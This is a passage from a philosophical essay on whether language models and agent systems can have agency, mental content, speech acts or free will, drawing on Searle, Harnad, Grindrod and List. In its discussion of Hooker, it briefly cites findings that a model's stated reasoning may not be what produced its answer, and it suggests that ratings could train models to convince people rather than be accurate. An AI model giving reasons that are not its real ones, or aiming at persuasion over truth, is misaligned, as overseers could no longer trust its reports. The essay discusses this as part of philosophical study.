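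Gubelmann therefore allows that such models may be a first small step towards non-biological organisms, which might one day become agents. He argues that "artificial speaker" is close to a contradiction in terms, because a system that is artificial, in the sense of being a mechanism with no goals of its own, cannot speak. If it comes to have such goals, it can speak but is no longer artificial.

The dilemma depends on using "artificial" to describe how a thing is organised, whereas the word usually describes where a thing came from. A cell that chemists assembled from scratch would be artificial in the usual sense, but it would also be an organism if it fed and repaired itself. So the dilemma leaves open whether engineers could build a speaker, and settles only what to call the result.

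In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) reach a similar verdict without relying on Kant. They start from embodied theories of mind, which hold that thinking arises from a living body's interaction with its surroundings, and set three conditions for autonomous agency. An agent must be an individual that produces and sustains itself through its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interaction with its environment rather than merely respond to it. They conclude that a language model fails the first two conditions and partly fails the third.

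Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It has no purposes, but it can take part in activities structured by human purposes, such as interviews and lessons. They think that treating language models as mere statistical machines hides how deeply the models change what people do.

How well the individuality condition fits depends on whether the candidate is the model, a running conversation or an agent system with a memory. Writing the rain poem does not affect the model, because its weights stay fixed, but it does affect the conversation. An agent system with a memory carries such effects from one task to another. However, none of these candidates keeps itself in existence. The company pays for the electricity, and if it stopped paying, nothing in the conversation would work to prevent the shutdown, whereas a starving bacterium changes its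 chemistry to stay alive. Ordinary chatbots therefore still do not meet the full condition.

### Is the organism premise argued for?

The remaining question is whether an agent has to be an organism. Gubelmann supports premise 4 mainly by contrasting a bacterium with a watch. A bacterium maintains its membrane and takes in energy for as long as it exists, so survival is a goal that nobody gave it, whereas a watch has only the purposes of its maker and owner. This is a good reason to think that self-maintenance is one way of having goals of one's own, but it does not show that self-maintenance is the only way, because a watch also cannot perceive, learn or choose between means. To find out whether self-maintenance is what matters, we would need something that has these other capacities but does not maintain itself. The nearest example is a language model in an agent system, but whether such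 a system is an agent is the question in dispute.

Self-maintenance is not enough for intentions either. Gubelmann is reluctant to say that a bacterium intends anything, but he thinks that a crow which drops a nut on the road intends to crack it. The crow differs from the bacterium in having flexible intelligence, which he also attributes to language models. He can say that intentions need both intelligence and a drive to survive, but he would then have to explain why intelligence produces intentions only when combined with that drive.

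He also points out that the premise fits the main theories of action, which range from Tyler Burge's view that agency begins with single-celled organisms to Donald Davidson's view that only rational beings have it. It fits in the sense that all their standard examples are alive. But Davidson's condition is rationality, and it would take a further argument to show that only organisms can be rational.

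Kant's own work gives doubtful support to the view that only living things can be free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he says that the moral law holds for every being with reason and a will, including God, who is not an organism. One of his examples of freedom is a man whose ruler threatens to hang him unless he gives false evidence against an honest person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he knows that he could give up his life for the sake of the moral law, and so he learns that he is free. This example is compatible with the view that only living things can be free, but it makes survival an odd model for a free being's goals.

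Kant also does not claim to know that organisms really have purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* explains that judgements about purposes in nature belong to what he calls reflective judgement. In section 78 Kant describes the principle behind these judgements as a maxim that holds only for us, because of how our understanding works. He says no human being could hope to understand even a blade of grass from mechanical causes alone, but he leaves open the possibility that it came about mechanically. If ascribing purposes to a plant is a rule for investigating it, doing so cannot by itself establish which things have goals of their own.

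Gubelmann can drop this part of Kant. He cites recent philosophers of biology who hold that biology needs explanations in terms of purposes, and that attempts to reduce these explanations to mechanical ones have largely failed. They may be right about organisms, but their work concerns what explaining living things requires, and it does not rule out purposes elsewhere.

A better argument for the premise is close to Barandiaran and Almendros's condition on norms. A bacterium that stops maintaining itself ceases to exist, so success and failure matter to the bacterium itself. If the chatbot writes a bad poem, the user is disappointed and the company may lose a customer, but it is hard to say what the chatbot has lost. This is a reason to connect having goals with being alive. The argument's weakness is that many human goals have nothing to do with staying alive. Someone may devote years to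 proving a theorem that does nothing to help her survive, and the goal is still hers. Whatever makes it hers might also be possible for something that does not keep itself alive.

### Reasons without an organism

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, proposes that behaviour is an action if it has two explanations, one from natural causes and one from reasons the agent gives for it. Chemistry and biology explain a mosquito's bite, and it would be silly to add that the mosquito deliberated. A hiccup also has only natural causes, but holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both causes and a reason.

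Hooker imagines a household robot that has not done the dishes. When he asks why, it answers that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it gets a protective coating. If he can routinely have such exchanges with the robot, Hooker thinks he can rationally regard it as an agent, even if it has no feelings and he knows its program well enough to predict everything it does. His view keeps Kant's second standpoint without the timeless self, and he agrees with Kant that predictability does not exclude freedom.

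Hooker also requires the reasons to be coherent in a demanding Kantian sense. Someone who lies because it is convenient in effect adopts a policy of lying for everyone in that position. But if everyone followed that policy, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer be convenient. Hooker concludes that such a lie has no coherent rationale and so is not an action. On his view every genuine action is ethical, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. Kant would not go this far, since he holds that a thief steals freely. Hooker accepts that his theory may leave no room for responsibility, but he thinks ethics can do without it.

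Kant's second standpoint is one that a being takes towards itself when it deliberates, whereas Hooker's is largely one that an observer takes towards the machine. This difference became more important once language models could produce a plausible reason for almost anything. A chatbot can justify buying the refundable ticket or the cheap one with equal fluency. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite experiments in which a model's written reasoning was not always what led to its answer. Hooker's account works only if the reasons a system gives are the ones that shaped what it did. The remark that travel plans often change came before the purchase, which is suggestive but does not show that the remark influenced it.

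Howells-Whitaker and Lazar take their account of autonomy from the political philosopher John Rawls, who adapted it from Kant. For Rawls, a person is a being with two moral powers. One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which means understanding fair terms of cooperation, applying them and being motivated by them. The other is a capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, roughly an idea of what would make one's life go well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. An artist who cares only about her work, and not about her own happiness, would still have a conception of the good in Rawls's sense.

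Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are arguing against the demand for sentience, but their argument also bears on premise 4. If a being's good consists of the ends that it has adopted and can revise, those ends need not include its own survival. A system could aim to learn as much as possible, for example, and it would fare better or worse depending on how close it came to that aim. On this view, rational autonomy depends on whether a system can adopt and revise ends, not on whether it is alive. To the worry that training supplies these ends, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that upbringing does much the same for people, a comparison that needs separate discussion.

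The hardest part for them is Rawls's requirement that a person act from principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. They read this as a demand for reliability, since a citizen who acts from principle, unlike one who merely complies, will keep obeying when it no longer suits him. Researchers could test an AI system for this by putting it in the majority in some simulated votes and in the minority in others, and checking whether it keeps to the same principles.

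A strict Kantian would object that we would also expect perfect reliability from a well-made turnspit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that Kant himself admits people cannot be certain they have acted from duty, so it would be unfair to demand such proof from a machine. This is a good answer to a demand for proof, but it does not show that being reliable is the same as acting from principle. Rawls designed his conception of the person to avoid disputed metaphysics, so a system could satisfy it without settling whether it was free in Kant's sense.

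Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that any current system has the two powers, and they doubt that a transformer network on its own ever will. They expect that developers would have to build the powers in deliberately. A person would also have to last long enough to exercise them, and a conversation of a few minutes probably does not. The ticket system would need to be able to ask whether saving users from losses was worth caring about, and to keep acting on its answer when its instructions conflicted with it, and buying one refundable ticket is not evidence that it can do either.

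## The Chinese room and whether outputs mean anything to the system

Before it bought the £45 ticket, the agent system wrote that travel plans often change. This could have been its reason for the purchase only if the words meant something to the system itself, and not just to the person reading them. Searle argued that running the right program is not enough to make a computer's words mean anything to the computer. His Chinese room argument, published more than forty years before ChatGPT, is still the usual starting point for this question.

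### The man in the room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responds to software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. If someone asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't say so. It relied on a "script", a store of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some people claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle calls their view strong AI, which holds that a computer with the right program has a mind. He has no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as tools for studying minds.

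To test strong AI, Searle imagines running such a program himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and a third, with rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, and they call what he hands back the answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually he becomes so good at following the rules, and the people outside so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. If he also receives stories and questions in English, he answers just as well, but he does so because he understands them.

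In the Chinese case, Searle has everything a computer gets from its program, and he doesn't understand a word of the stories. He concludes that the computer doesn't understand them either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out a more general version that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They operate on symbols according to their form, whatever the symbols mean.
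2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. A thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantic content nor is enough to produce it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

The room is meant to support the third premise, since the man has all the syntax and none of the content. Searle denies only that running a program is enough for thinking. He says that machines can obviously think, because brains are machines, and that an artefact could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Martians with a different chemistry might have minds too, but only research could settle this, just as only research could settle whether something chemically unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

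### Original and derived intentionality

A desire is always for something, and a reason for buying a ticket has to be about the ticket or the journey. A system with no contents of its own would therefore have neither desires nor reasons, so it could not have intentional agency. It also could not be free in any sense that involves acting for reasons. Even the will as Kant describes it needs contents, because it acts on an idea of a law.

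People would still say that the ticket system preferred refundable fares, just as they say that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle argues that we naturally talk this way because our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we describe them as if the purposes were theirs. On his view, any intentionality a computer appears to have comes from the people who program and use it, so the preference for refundable fares would really be the company's or the user's.

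Searle holds that original intentionality has to be at least potentially conscious, so a system without experience could not have it. Daniel Dennett, one of his earliest critics, rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality because he thinks all intentionality is derived, including our own. In his view, we ascribe beliefs and desires to people, animals and machines because doing so helps us predict what they will do. If he is right, the ticket system's preference could be of the same kind as its user's. Fred Dretske and others treat aboutness as a relation to the world that needs no interpreter. On their account, a photograph of Alan Turing is about Turing even if everyone who sees it thinks it shows somebody else.

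The photograph also shows that having content is not enough for agency, since it depicts something but has no desires. If Searle is right, generative AI systems are not intentional agents, but if he is wrong, it would not follow that they are.

### Four replies

According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rules, stored symbols and scratch paper understands Chinese, and the man is only one part of it, like a computer's processor. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

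Even if the man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, something in him could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Copeland's point that parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not. David Cole argues that the Chinese answers are not the man's own. If someone asks in Chinese what he had for breakfast, the reply does not depend on what he ate. The same program might even answer questions in Chinese from one set of memories and questions in Korean from another. If anyone understands the questions, it would be a "virtual mind" that the running program creates, distinct from both the man and the room. Similarly, if the symbols controlled a giant robot that smashed up Tokyo, the man would not be guilty, because he would not be the agent.

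The virtual mind resembles the Assistant character that a language model produces. Some philosophers consider this character a better candidate for a mind than the model itself. But the virtual mind reply only identifies what might understand, and gives no evidence that it does. Searle rightly objects that correct answers cannot be that evidence, because the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough for understanding. His own argument is also incomplete, because the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that no other mind in the room understands it.

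Supporters of the robot reply agree with Searle that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose putting it in a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle answers that the camera would only give more symbols to the man, who would not know that they came from a camera, or that some of the symbols he handed back were moving an arm.

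Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the computational theory of mind, objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, and that other links might work. Many philosophers think that words refer to things through causal connections, whether or not any component of the system knows about those connections. For example, no part of a person's brain needs to know that it is connected to an eye. On this view, the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system's symbols lack meaning. Searle thinks it does, because he ties meaning to consciousness.

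In the brain simulator reply, a program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. Searle replaces the computer with water pipes and has the man turn the valves, each of which corresponds to one synapse, a connection between nerve cells. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's ability to produce mental contents.

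This answer is weaker than the original argument because it relies on the feeling that plumbing could not understand anything, not just on what the man knows. Searle also doesn't say what the missing power is. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job. The person would keep speaking exactly as before, but on Searle's view they would at some point stop meaning anything by it, and nothing in their behaviour would show when.

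According to the other minds reply, we know only from their behaviour that other people understand Chinese, so we should judge computers by the same standard. Searle answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it, and that the right computations could occur without it. This is fair, but if understanding makes no difference to behaviour, it is hard to see how evolution could have selected for it. Searle also considers more than behaviour. He attributes minds to apes and dogs partly because they are made of similar stuff to us, and he would attribute a mind to a convincing robot only until he learned that it ran on a program.

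### From a rule book to a trained network

Searle meant his argument to cover any program, including a neural network. The man in the room could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand, but this would not teach him any Chinese. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so at one multiplication a second he would take more than 2,000 years to produce one token.

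Language models nonetheless give the brain simulator reply some force. Paul and Patricia Churchland, who regard the brain as a kind of neural network, agreed with Searle that systems like Schank's understand nothing, and thought these systems used the wrong kind of computation. Andy Clark similarly argued that the brain owes its abilities to flexible structures at a much finer level than explicit rules, and that a neural network could share those structures. But a language model is not a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain, so it supports the reply only to the extent that it shares the relevant structures.

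The systems reply gains more from replacing the man with a chip. In the original example, the man is the only part that could plausibly understand anything, since the rules are just paper. A chip contains no such person, only transistors that change state. The system also uses billions of learned numerical values to produce its answer, and researchers can examine whether any of them function as a belief about hamburgers.

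The other minds reply loses force, at least if a system's conversation is the only evidence. A model trained on human writing would produce sentences like those of someone who understands, whether or not it understood anything. In a 2024 example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT first said that it understood English words and then, when questioned further, that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither answer is good evidence of whether it understood. Critics also can no longer dismiss the room as science fiction, as Robert Damper did in 2001, because no program then came close to conversing like a native speaker.

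Training also matters for theories on which content depends on a system's history. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines do not literally add, because people use them to add. He thought states acquire genuine content through natural selection or learning, and that most artificial states are like counterfeit money, which can look perfect but has the wrong origin. A rule book written by programmers also has the wrong origin, but a trained network has at least learned something, so Dretske's theory does not exclude it in the same way.

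### What the thought experiment can show

If the man learns no Chinese, then running the right program is not enough to make whatever runs it understand. This part of the argument is secure, and it applies equally to a trained network. But to show that a chatbot understands nothing, Searle also has to establish that no understanding arises anywhere else in the room, and for this he relies mostly on intuition.

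The Churchlands answered the Chinese room argument with a parallel case. Someone waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is false, and the room stays dark because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible light. Similarly, watching a man carry out a computation with a pencil may tell us little about what the same computation does at full speed. Tim Maudlin disagrees that slowness matters, since an alien that thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. But the Churchlands' example also shows, apart from any point about speed, that a process can give rise to a familiar phenomenon even when we can't see how.

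Gottfried Leibniz used a similar thought experiment more than two centuries before Searle. He imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it as in a mill, and said that the visitor would find only parts pushing one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would not see any thoughts either, and brains do think. Intuition can also lead us to see a mind that isn't there. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. We may feel sure that a chatbot understands rain when we read its poem about rain, and equally sure that it doesn't when we picture its arithmetic done on paper. To decide which intuition is right, we need a theory of what gives a system's internal states their content.

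### Symbol grounding and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply, turned the question into one that engineers might be able to answer. In 1990 he described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, as *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recounts.

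The symbol grounding problem is how a system's symbols can have meaning for the system itself. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that the words in a book have no meaning for the book. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that Harnad differed from Searle in targeting symbolic AI, which works on symbols by explicit rules, and in thinking that the problem could be solved.

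*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's solution, in which a system first forms copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. It then reduces these copies to the features that distinguish one category from another, and attaches elementary symbols to the categories. The remaining symbols can be built from the elementary ones. For example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn "zebra" from a description.

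*How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents* (2015) points out that Harnad's problem concerns reference to physical things, and that solving it would not automatically explain aboutness in general. So linking the ticket system to the world might make "£45" refer to a fare, but the system would also need some grasp of what it is to lose money or to care about a customer.

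*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* calls the problem ill-posed because it assumes that thinking consists of operations on ready-made symbols. Language models instead turn tokens into learned lists of numbers, called vectors. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for vectors. The numbers for "rain" are related to the numbers for "cloud", but it is still unclear how either could relate to the weather. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also treats text without any link to experience as ungrounded.

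In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this point to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages well enough to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

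The octopus story supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a system trained only on text will fail in unfamiliar situations. This claim has held up poorly, as current chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, partly because their training data contains far more than two islanders' messages. The second claim is that the octopus would mean nothing by its advice even if the advice were good. Bender and Koller argue for this in principle, on the ground that text contains only the form of language, not its meaning.

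Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, replies that patterns of form can carry information about meaning. In an early study of word vectors, the step from "man" to "woman" had roughly the same direction and length as the step from "king" to "queen", although no text had labelled those words by gender. His reply shows that a model can acquire some information about meaning, but not that its words refer to anything, since a step between vectors relates words only to other words.

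Tests of grounding that use written prompts have the same limitation. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes prompts that included an invented word, "kluben", for which models had to construct a meaning. A good answer would show skill in relating a new word to known ones, a skill that Harnad's dictionary learner could also develop.

### How a text-trained model might mean something

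On conceptual role theories, a state gets its meaning from its connections with other states. A state might represent kiwis because it connects in the right way to the states for "bird" and "flightless". Language models have an enormous number of such connections, so these theories are the easiest for them to satisfy. But connections alone may not settle what the words refer to. Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language that nobody had ever used to refer to anything. The model could predict the next token just as impressively, but its words wouldn't be about anything.

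Coelho Mollo and Millière look to a model's training history instead. On their account, which Grindrod sets out, a state is about something if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing through a causal link, and the system must have acquired, through selection or learning, a function that involves the world. A frog's visual system has the function of helping it catch flies, so the frog makes a mistake when it shoots its tongue at a speck of dirt. Without such a function, there would be no difference between misrepresenting a thing and merely reacting to it.

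Language models can meet the condition on causal links through text, much as people today can talk about Aristotle because a chain of writings leads back to him. The condition on functions is harder to meet. In 2021 Patrick Butlin argued that predicting the next word is a task about words, not the world, though he has since modified this position. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that later training can add the missing function, for instance when people rate answers for truth and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. A model might also pick up a standard of correctness from examples in a prompt, or learn the rules of a game such as noughts and crosses from records of play.

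Grindrod finds it odd that post-training, a minor stage of training, could give a model's outputs meaning when base models already write impressive text. This objection is not very strong, because the stage that produces most of a system's skill need not be the one that gives its states their content, and post-training also rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming. A better objection is that human ratings reward answers that people believe, which are not always true. A model might then acquire the function of convincing people rather than representing the world.

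Grindrod's own solution separates the meaning of words from the contents of minds. He draws on Ruth Millikan, who explains a word's meaning by its history. People keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, much as a trait survives because of what it does for an organism. An ant whose trail happens to spell out "Nero played while Rome burned" has said nothing, because the history of those words played no part in producing the trail. A language model, by contrast, produces those words because it was trained on how people used them. Grindrod concludes that the model's words are meaningful whether or not it intends to communicate.

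He also uses Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal with the named thing directly and can add to what people know about it, while consumers rely on what producers have passed on. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a model trained on text is a consumer of every name it uses.

This is a plausible account of what the words mean, but it gives little support to the claim that the system is an agent. Grindrod thinks that the training at the core of these models fails plausible conditions for mental content. On his view, "rain" in the chatbot's poem can mean rain even if the system has no thought of rain. Similarly, "travel plans often change" could be a true and meaningful English sentence without being the system's reason for anything. To have a reason, the system would need internal states with contents of their own, which Coelho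 Mollo and Millière's account would allow but Grindrod's does not provide.

### Models with images and tools

Many current models also take images, which software converts into vectors that the network processes together with those for words. This is closer to what Harnad proposed, because the network learns to sort patterns from a camera and connects the results with words. Searle's answer to the robot reply would be the same, since the man would receive more numbers without knowing they came from a picture. That answer would persuade only those who already agree that causal links are not enough. A more practical doubt is that people chose, took and often captioned the pictures in the training data, so much of the model's contact with the world still depends on people.

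Tools make a bigger difference. When the ticket system reads a fare from the booking site, its note that the ticket costs £45 depends on the actual price that morning. If it reads the wrong figure, the payment may fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot that reports "I am now in the clock-room". The report is about that robot, even if a listener thinks it is about another one, because the robot's location helped to cause it. In the same way, the note is about the fare because the fare helped to cause it.

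An agent system that runs a chemistry experiment and records the result may count as a producer in Evans's sense, because it adds information that no person had written down. Grindrod's claim that language models are only consumers fits text-only models better than these systems. Better reference to fares and chemicals would remove one reason for denying that a system could have goals, but it would not give the system any.

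### Do chatbots perform speech acts?

Even if a chatbot's words have meaning, the chatbot might not be telling anyone anything. Gubelmann argued that it can't be, because only organisms have intentions, but much of the dispute does not depend on that premise. Green's *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* uses J. L. Austin's distinctions to separate three claims that people often treat as one.

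| Act | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phatic | Producing words as words of a language, in keeping with its grammar | Repeating a Swahili sentence without knowing what it means |
| Locutionary | Producing them with an understanding of what they mean | An actor saying "The dog barks" on stage |
| Illocutionary | Committing oneself by producing them | Telling a visitor that the dog barks |

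Green argues that language models at least perform phatic acts. A model's output depends on grammar, so it consists of real words with their usual meaning. Dust that settles in the shape of a Swahili sentence contains no words, because grammar had no part in arranging it. He therefore thinks Bender and her co-authors are wrong to infer from a model's lack of communicative intent that its text has no meaning. He takes no position on whether models understand or assert anything. A phatic act in this sense requires so little that performing one is hardly evidence of agency.

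Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that language models cannot assert anything or perform any other speech act. On his view, a speaker who asserts something must intend the hearer to recognise what she is trying to do. This requires a theory of mind, which is a kind of causal knowledge about how beliefs and desires lead people to act. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tiehen argues that language models cannot learn causal relations and therefore have no theory of mind. Models do fairly well on tests of theory of mind, but he attributes this to a different mechanism from the one people use.

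The premise about causes is the most doubtful. Correlations are often not enough to discover what causes what, but people's writing also contains reports of experiments and explicit statements about causes. An agent system can even try something and see what happens. Requiring a theory of mind may also be too strict, since small children ask for things and refuse them before they can pass the standard tests for one. Tiehen's appeal to a different mechanism would also need more support, because a different mechanism could still be a way of understanding other minds.

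Other philosophers define speech acts by the commitments they create. Suppose a railway company's chatbot tells a customer that she can claim a refund until Thursday. If a clerk had said this, the customer could hold the clerk to it. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) argues that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments towards particular people, and that treating the chatbot as someone's proxy does not explain who has these commitments. Responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot, which cannot bear it in the ordinary sense. He concludes that either chatbots do not speak and people fundamentally misunderstand their output, or we need a broader concept of responsibility.

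The refund case poses less of a dilemma than Löhr suggests. A company can commit itself in advance to what its chatbot tells customers, as it does to a printed price list, even if nobody there knows about a particular message. It is harder to find anyone committed to a general-purpose chatbot's opinion about whether a customer should leave her husband. No company has undertaken to defend that opinion, yet the customer may take it as advice.

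Leighton (2026) argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that language models are sensitive to the norms of language, because they can follow and adapt to them, but that they cannot own a commitment or answer for it. Leighton warns that confusing this sensitivity with accountability could let developers and companies escape responsibility for harm.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, agrees that current models undertake no commitments, but he denies that greater ability could change this. To be committed, a speaker must have a place in a practice where others can challenge her, sanction her and withdraw their trust. He leaves open whether future institutions could give a system such a place. On this view, standing as a speaker is a poor guide to agency, since people could give a chatbot a reputation to lose and a fund for compensating those it misled without giving it any goals of its own,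 or refuse that standing to a system that did have goals.

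## Free will defined by capacities: intentions, options and control

Judges have to decide whether people acted of their own free will, and they do so without a theory of meaning or of self-given law. They treat a planned killing differently from harm done while sleepwalking. The killer intended the act, could have refrained, and acted because of her intention. None of this is true of the sleepwalker. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds a definition of free will from such distinctions and applies it to machines. He wants the definition to be strict enough to separate the killer from the sleepwalker without requiring powers no human has, such as overriding the laws of nature.

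### Three conditions

On List's account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Intentional agency: it can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it could take more than one course of action.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List defines the states in the first condition without mentioning feelings. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how things are to be, or ranks several ways they might be. The ticket system would have such states if it represented the two fares and ranked the refundable one first. Whether models contain such states is largely an empirical question, which studies of their internals address.

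Some philosophers think free will does not require the second condition, having alternative options. Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's account, sometimes took this view. His example was Martin Luther, who allegedly said he could do no other when he refused to renounce his criticism of the Church. People regard the refusal as free, although Luther apparently had no alternative. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do.

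List argues that agents have options by looking at how we explain their actions. When we explain why someone voted for a party, we assume that she could have chosen among several parties, compared them in light of what she wanted, and picked one on that basis. The second and third assumptions make no sense without the first. We would explain why a system bought the £45 ticket rather than the £38 one in the same way. List concludes that anyone who explains a system's behaviour like this must grant that it has options. He thinks it can have them even if its underlying computation is deterministic, though incompatibilists dispute this.

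This argument proves slightly less than List needs. Suppose the £38 fare had sold out a second before the purchase, but the booking page had not yet updated. The system's preference would still explain why it bought the £45 ticket, although it could not have bought the £38 one. So the explanation requires only that the system represented two options, not that both were open.

The third condition is the most exact. A state of an agent is a difference-making cause of an action if two counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened, are both true:

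1. Without that state, the agent would not perform the action.
2. With that state, the agent would perform the action in other, similar circumstances as well.

List gives the example of raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without the intention to vote "yes", he would have kept his arm down, and with it, he would have raised his arm even if he had been sitting in a different chair. The movement depended less on the exact pattern of nerve firing at that moment, because a slightly different pattern could have carried the same intention, and his arm would still have gone up. The intention therefore explains the movement better than the pattern does, although his brain had to be in some physical state for him to have the intention.

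In the ticket example, the candidate state is a preference for refundable fares when plans are uncertain. If the system would have bought the £45 ticket even without this preference, because its button was at the top of the page, the first counterfactual is false. If the system has the same preference about a trip to York and still buys the cheap ticket, the second is probably false. The chain of thought also includes the remark that travel plans often change. If deleting that remark would not have changed the purchase, the remark did not make the difference, though the preference still might have. One purchase cannot settle any of this. Repeated purchases would help, but they vary the system's inputs rather than the internal state that the counterfactuals are about.

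List also points out that people usually influence one another more effectively with information and motives than by acting on the brain directly. The same is true of chatbots, since telling the ticket system that the user's plans are firm is more likely to change the purchase than altering a few of the system's weights. But this is weak evidence that chatbots have beliefs and goals. A word processor also responds better to its menus than to changes in single transistors, and nobody thinks its menu settings are beliefs.

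List attributes free will to the whole system that makes the choices, not to the computer it runs on, just as we call a person, not her brain, free. In the ticket example, that favours the agent system over the model. It also means that a standing instruction to prefer refundable fares need not rule out causal control. If the system's representation of the instruction made the difference to the purchase, the system meets the third condition wherever the preference came from.

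### The intentional stance

List uses Dennett's intentional stance to establish whether a system meets these conditions. Taking this stance towards a thing means ascribing beliefs and goals to it and expecting it to do whatever would serve those goals, given those beliefs. Taking the physical stance means predicting its behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. This works well for air molecules but is useless for predicting whether a colleague will come to work on Monday. Her belief that it is Monday and her wish to keep her job predict that quite well.

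For Dennett, an intentional system is simply anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", a definition that List quotes. Many people object that this makes agency a matter of interpretation. List agrees, and treats success with the stance as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. He compares this success to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself. A person could have either without the other. He also compares agency to gravity, which physicists believe in because it explains how bodies move, and which they take to be real whether or not anyone uses it in an explanation.

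The change means that successful prediction can mislead us about whether a system is intentional. On Dennett's definition, any system that we predict well in this way is an intentional system. On List's view, we could predict it well for years and then discover that it had no beliefs or goals, much as a licensed driver can turn out to be unable to drive.

Dennett and List both reject the objection that an AI system cannot be free because it is only a mechanism. Dennett observes that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, none of which thinks. List adds that a correct description at one level does not make a description at another level false. A doctor may need to know about a patient's nerve signals, but an explanation of why the patient keeps promises has to mention the patient's reasons. An engineer can likewise describe a computer as current flowing through chips or as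 a program that sorts invoices. So the fact that a language model computes probabilities for tokens does not show that it has no goals.

### The thermostat and the chess computer

List thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent gives a clearly better explanation than not doing so. If every useful ascription of goals counted, free will would be very common. We can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees, "believes" that it is colder, and "chooses" to turn on the heating. We can also say that a chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best on its objective function, a formula for rating positions. List denies free will to both. We can explain the thermostat just as well as a switch that closes below a set temperature. We can describe the chess computer as a rule that assigns exactly one next position to each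 position on the board. Neither description mentions choice, and by some standards both are simpler than the ones that do.

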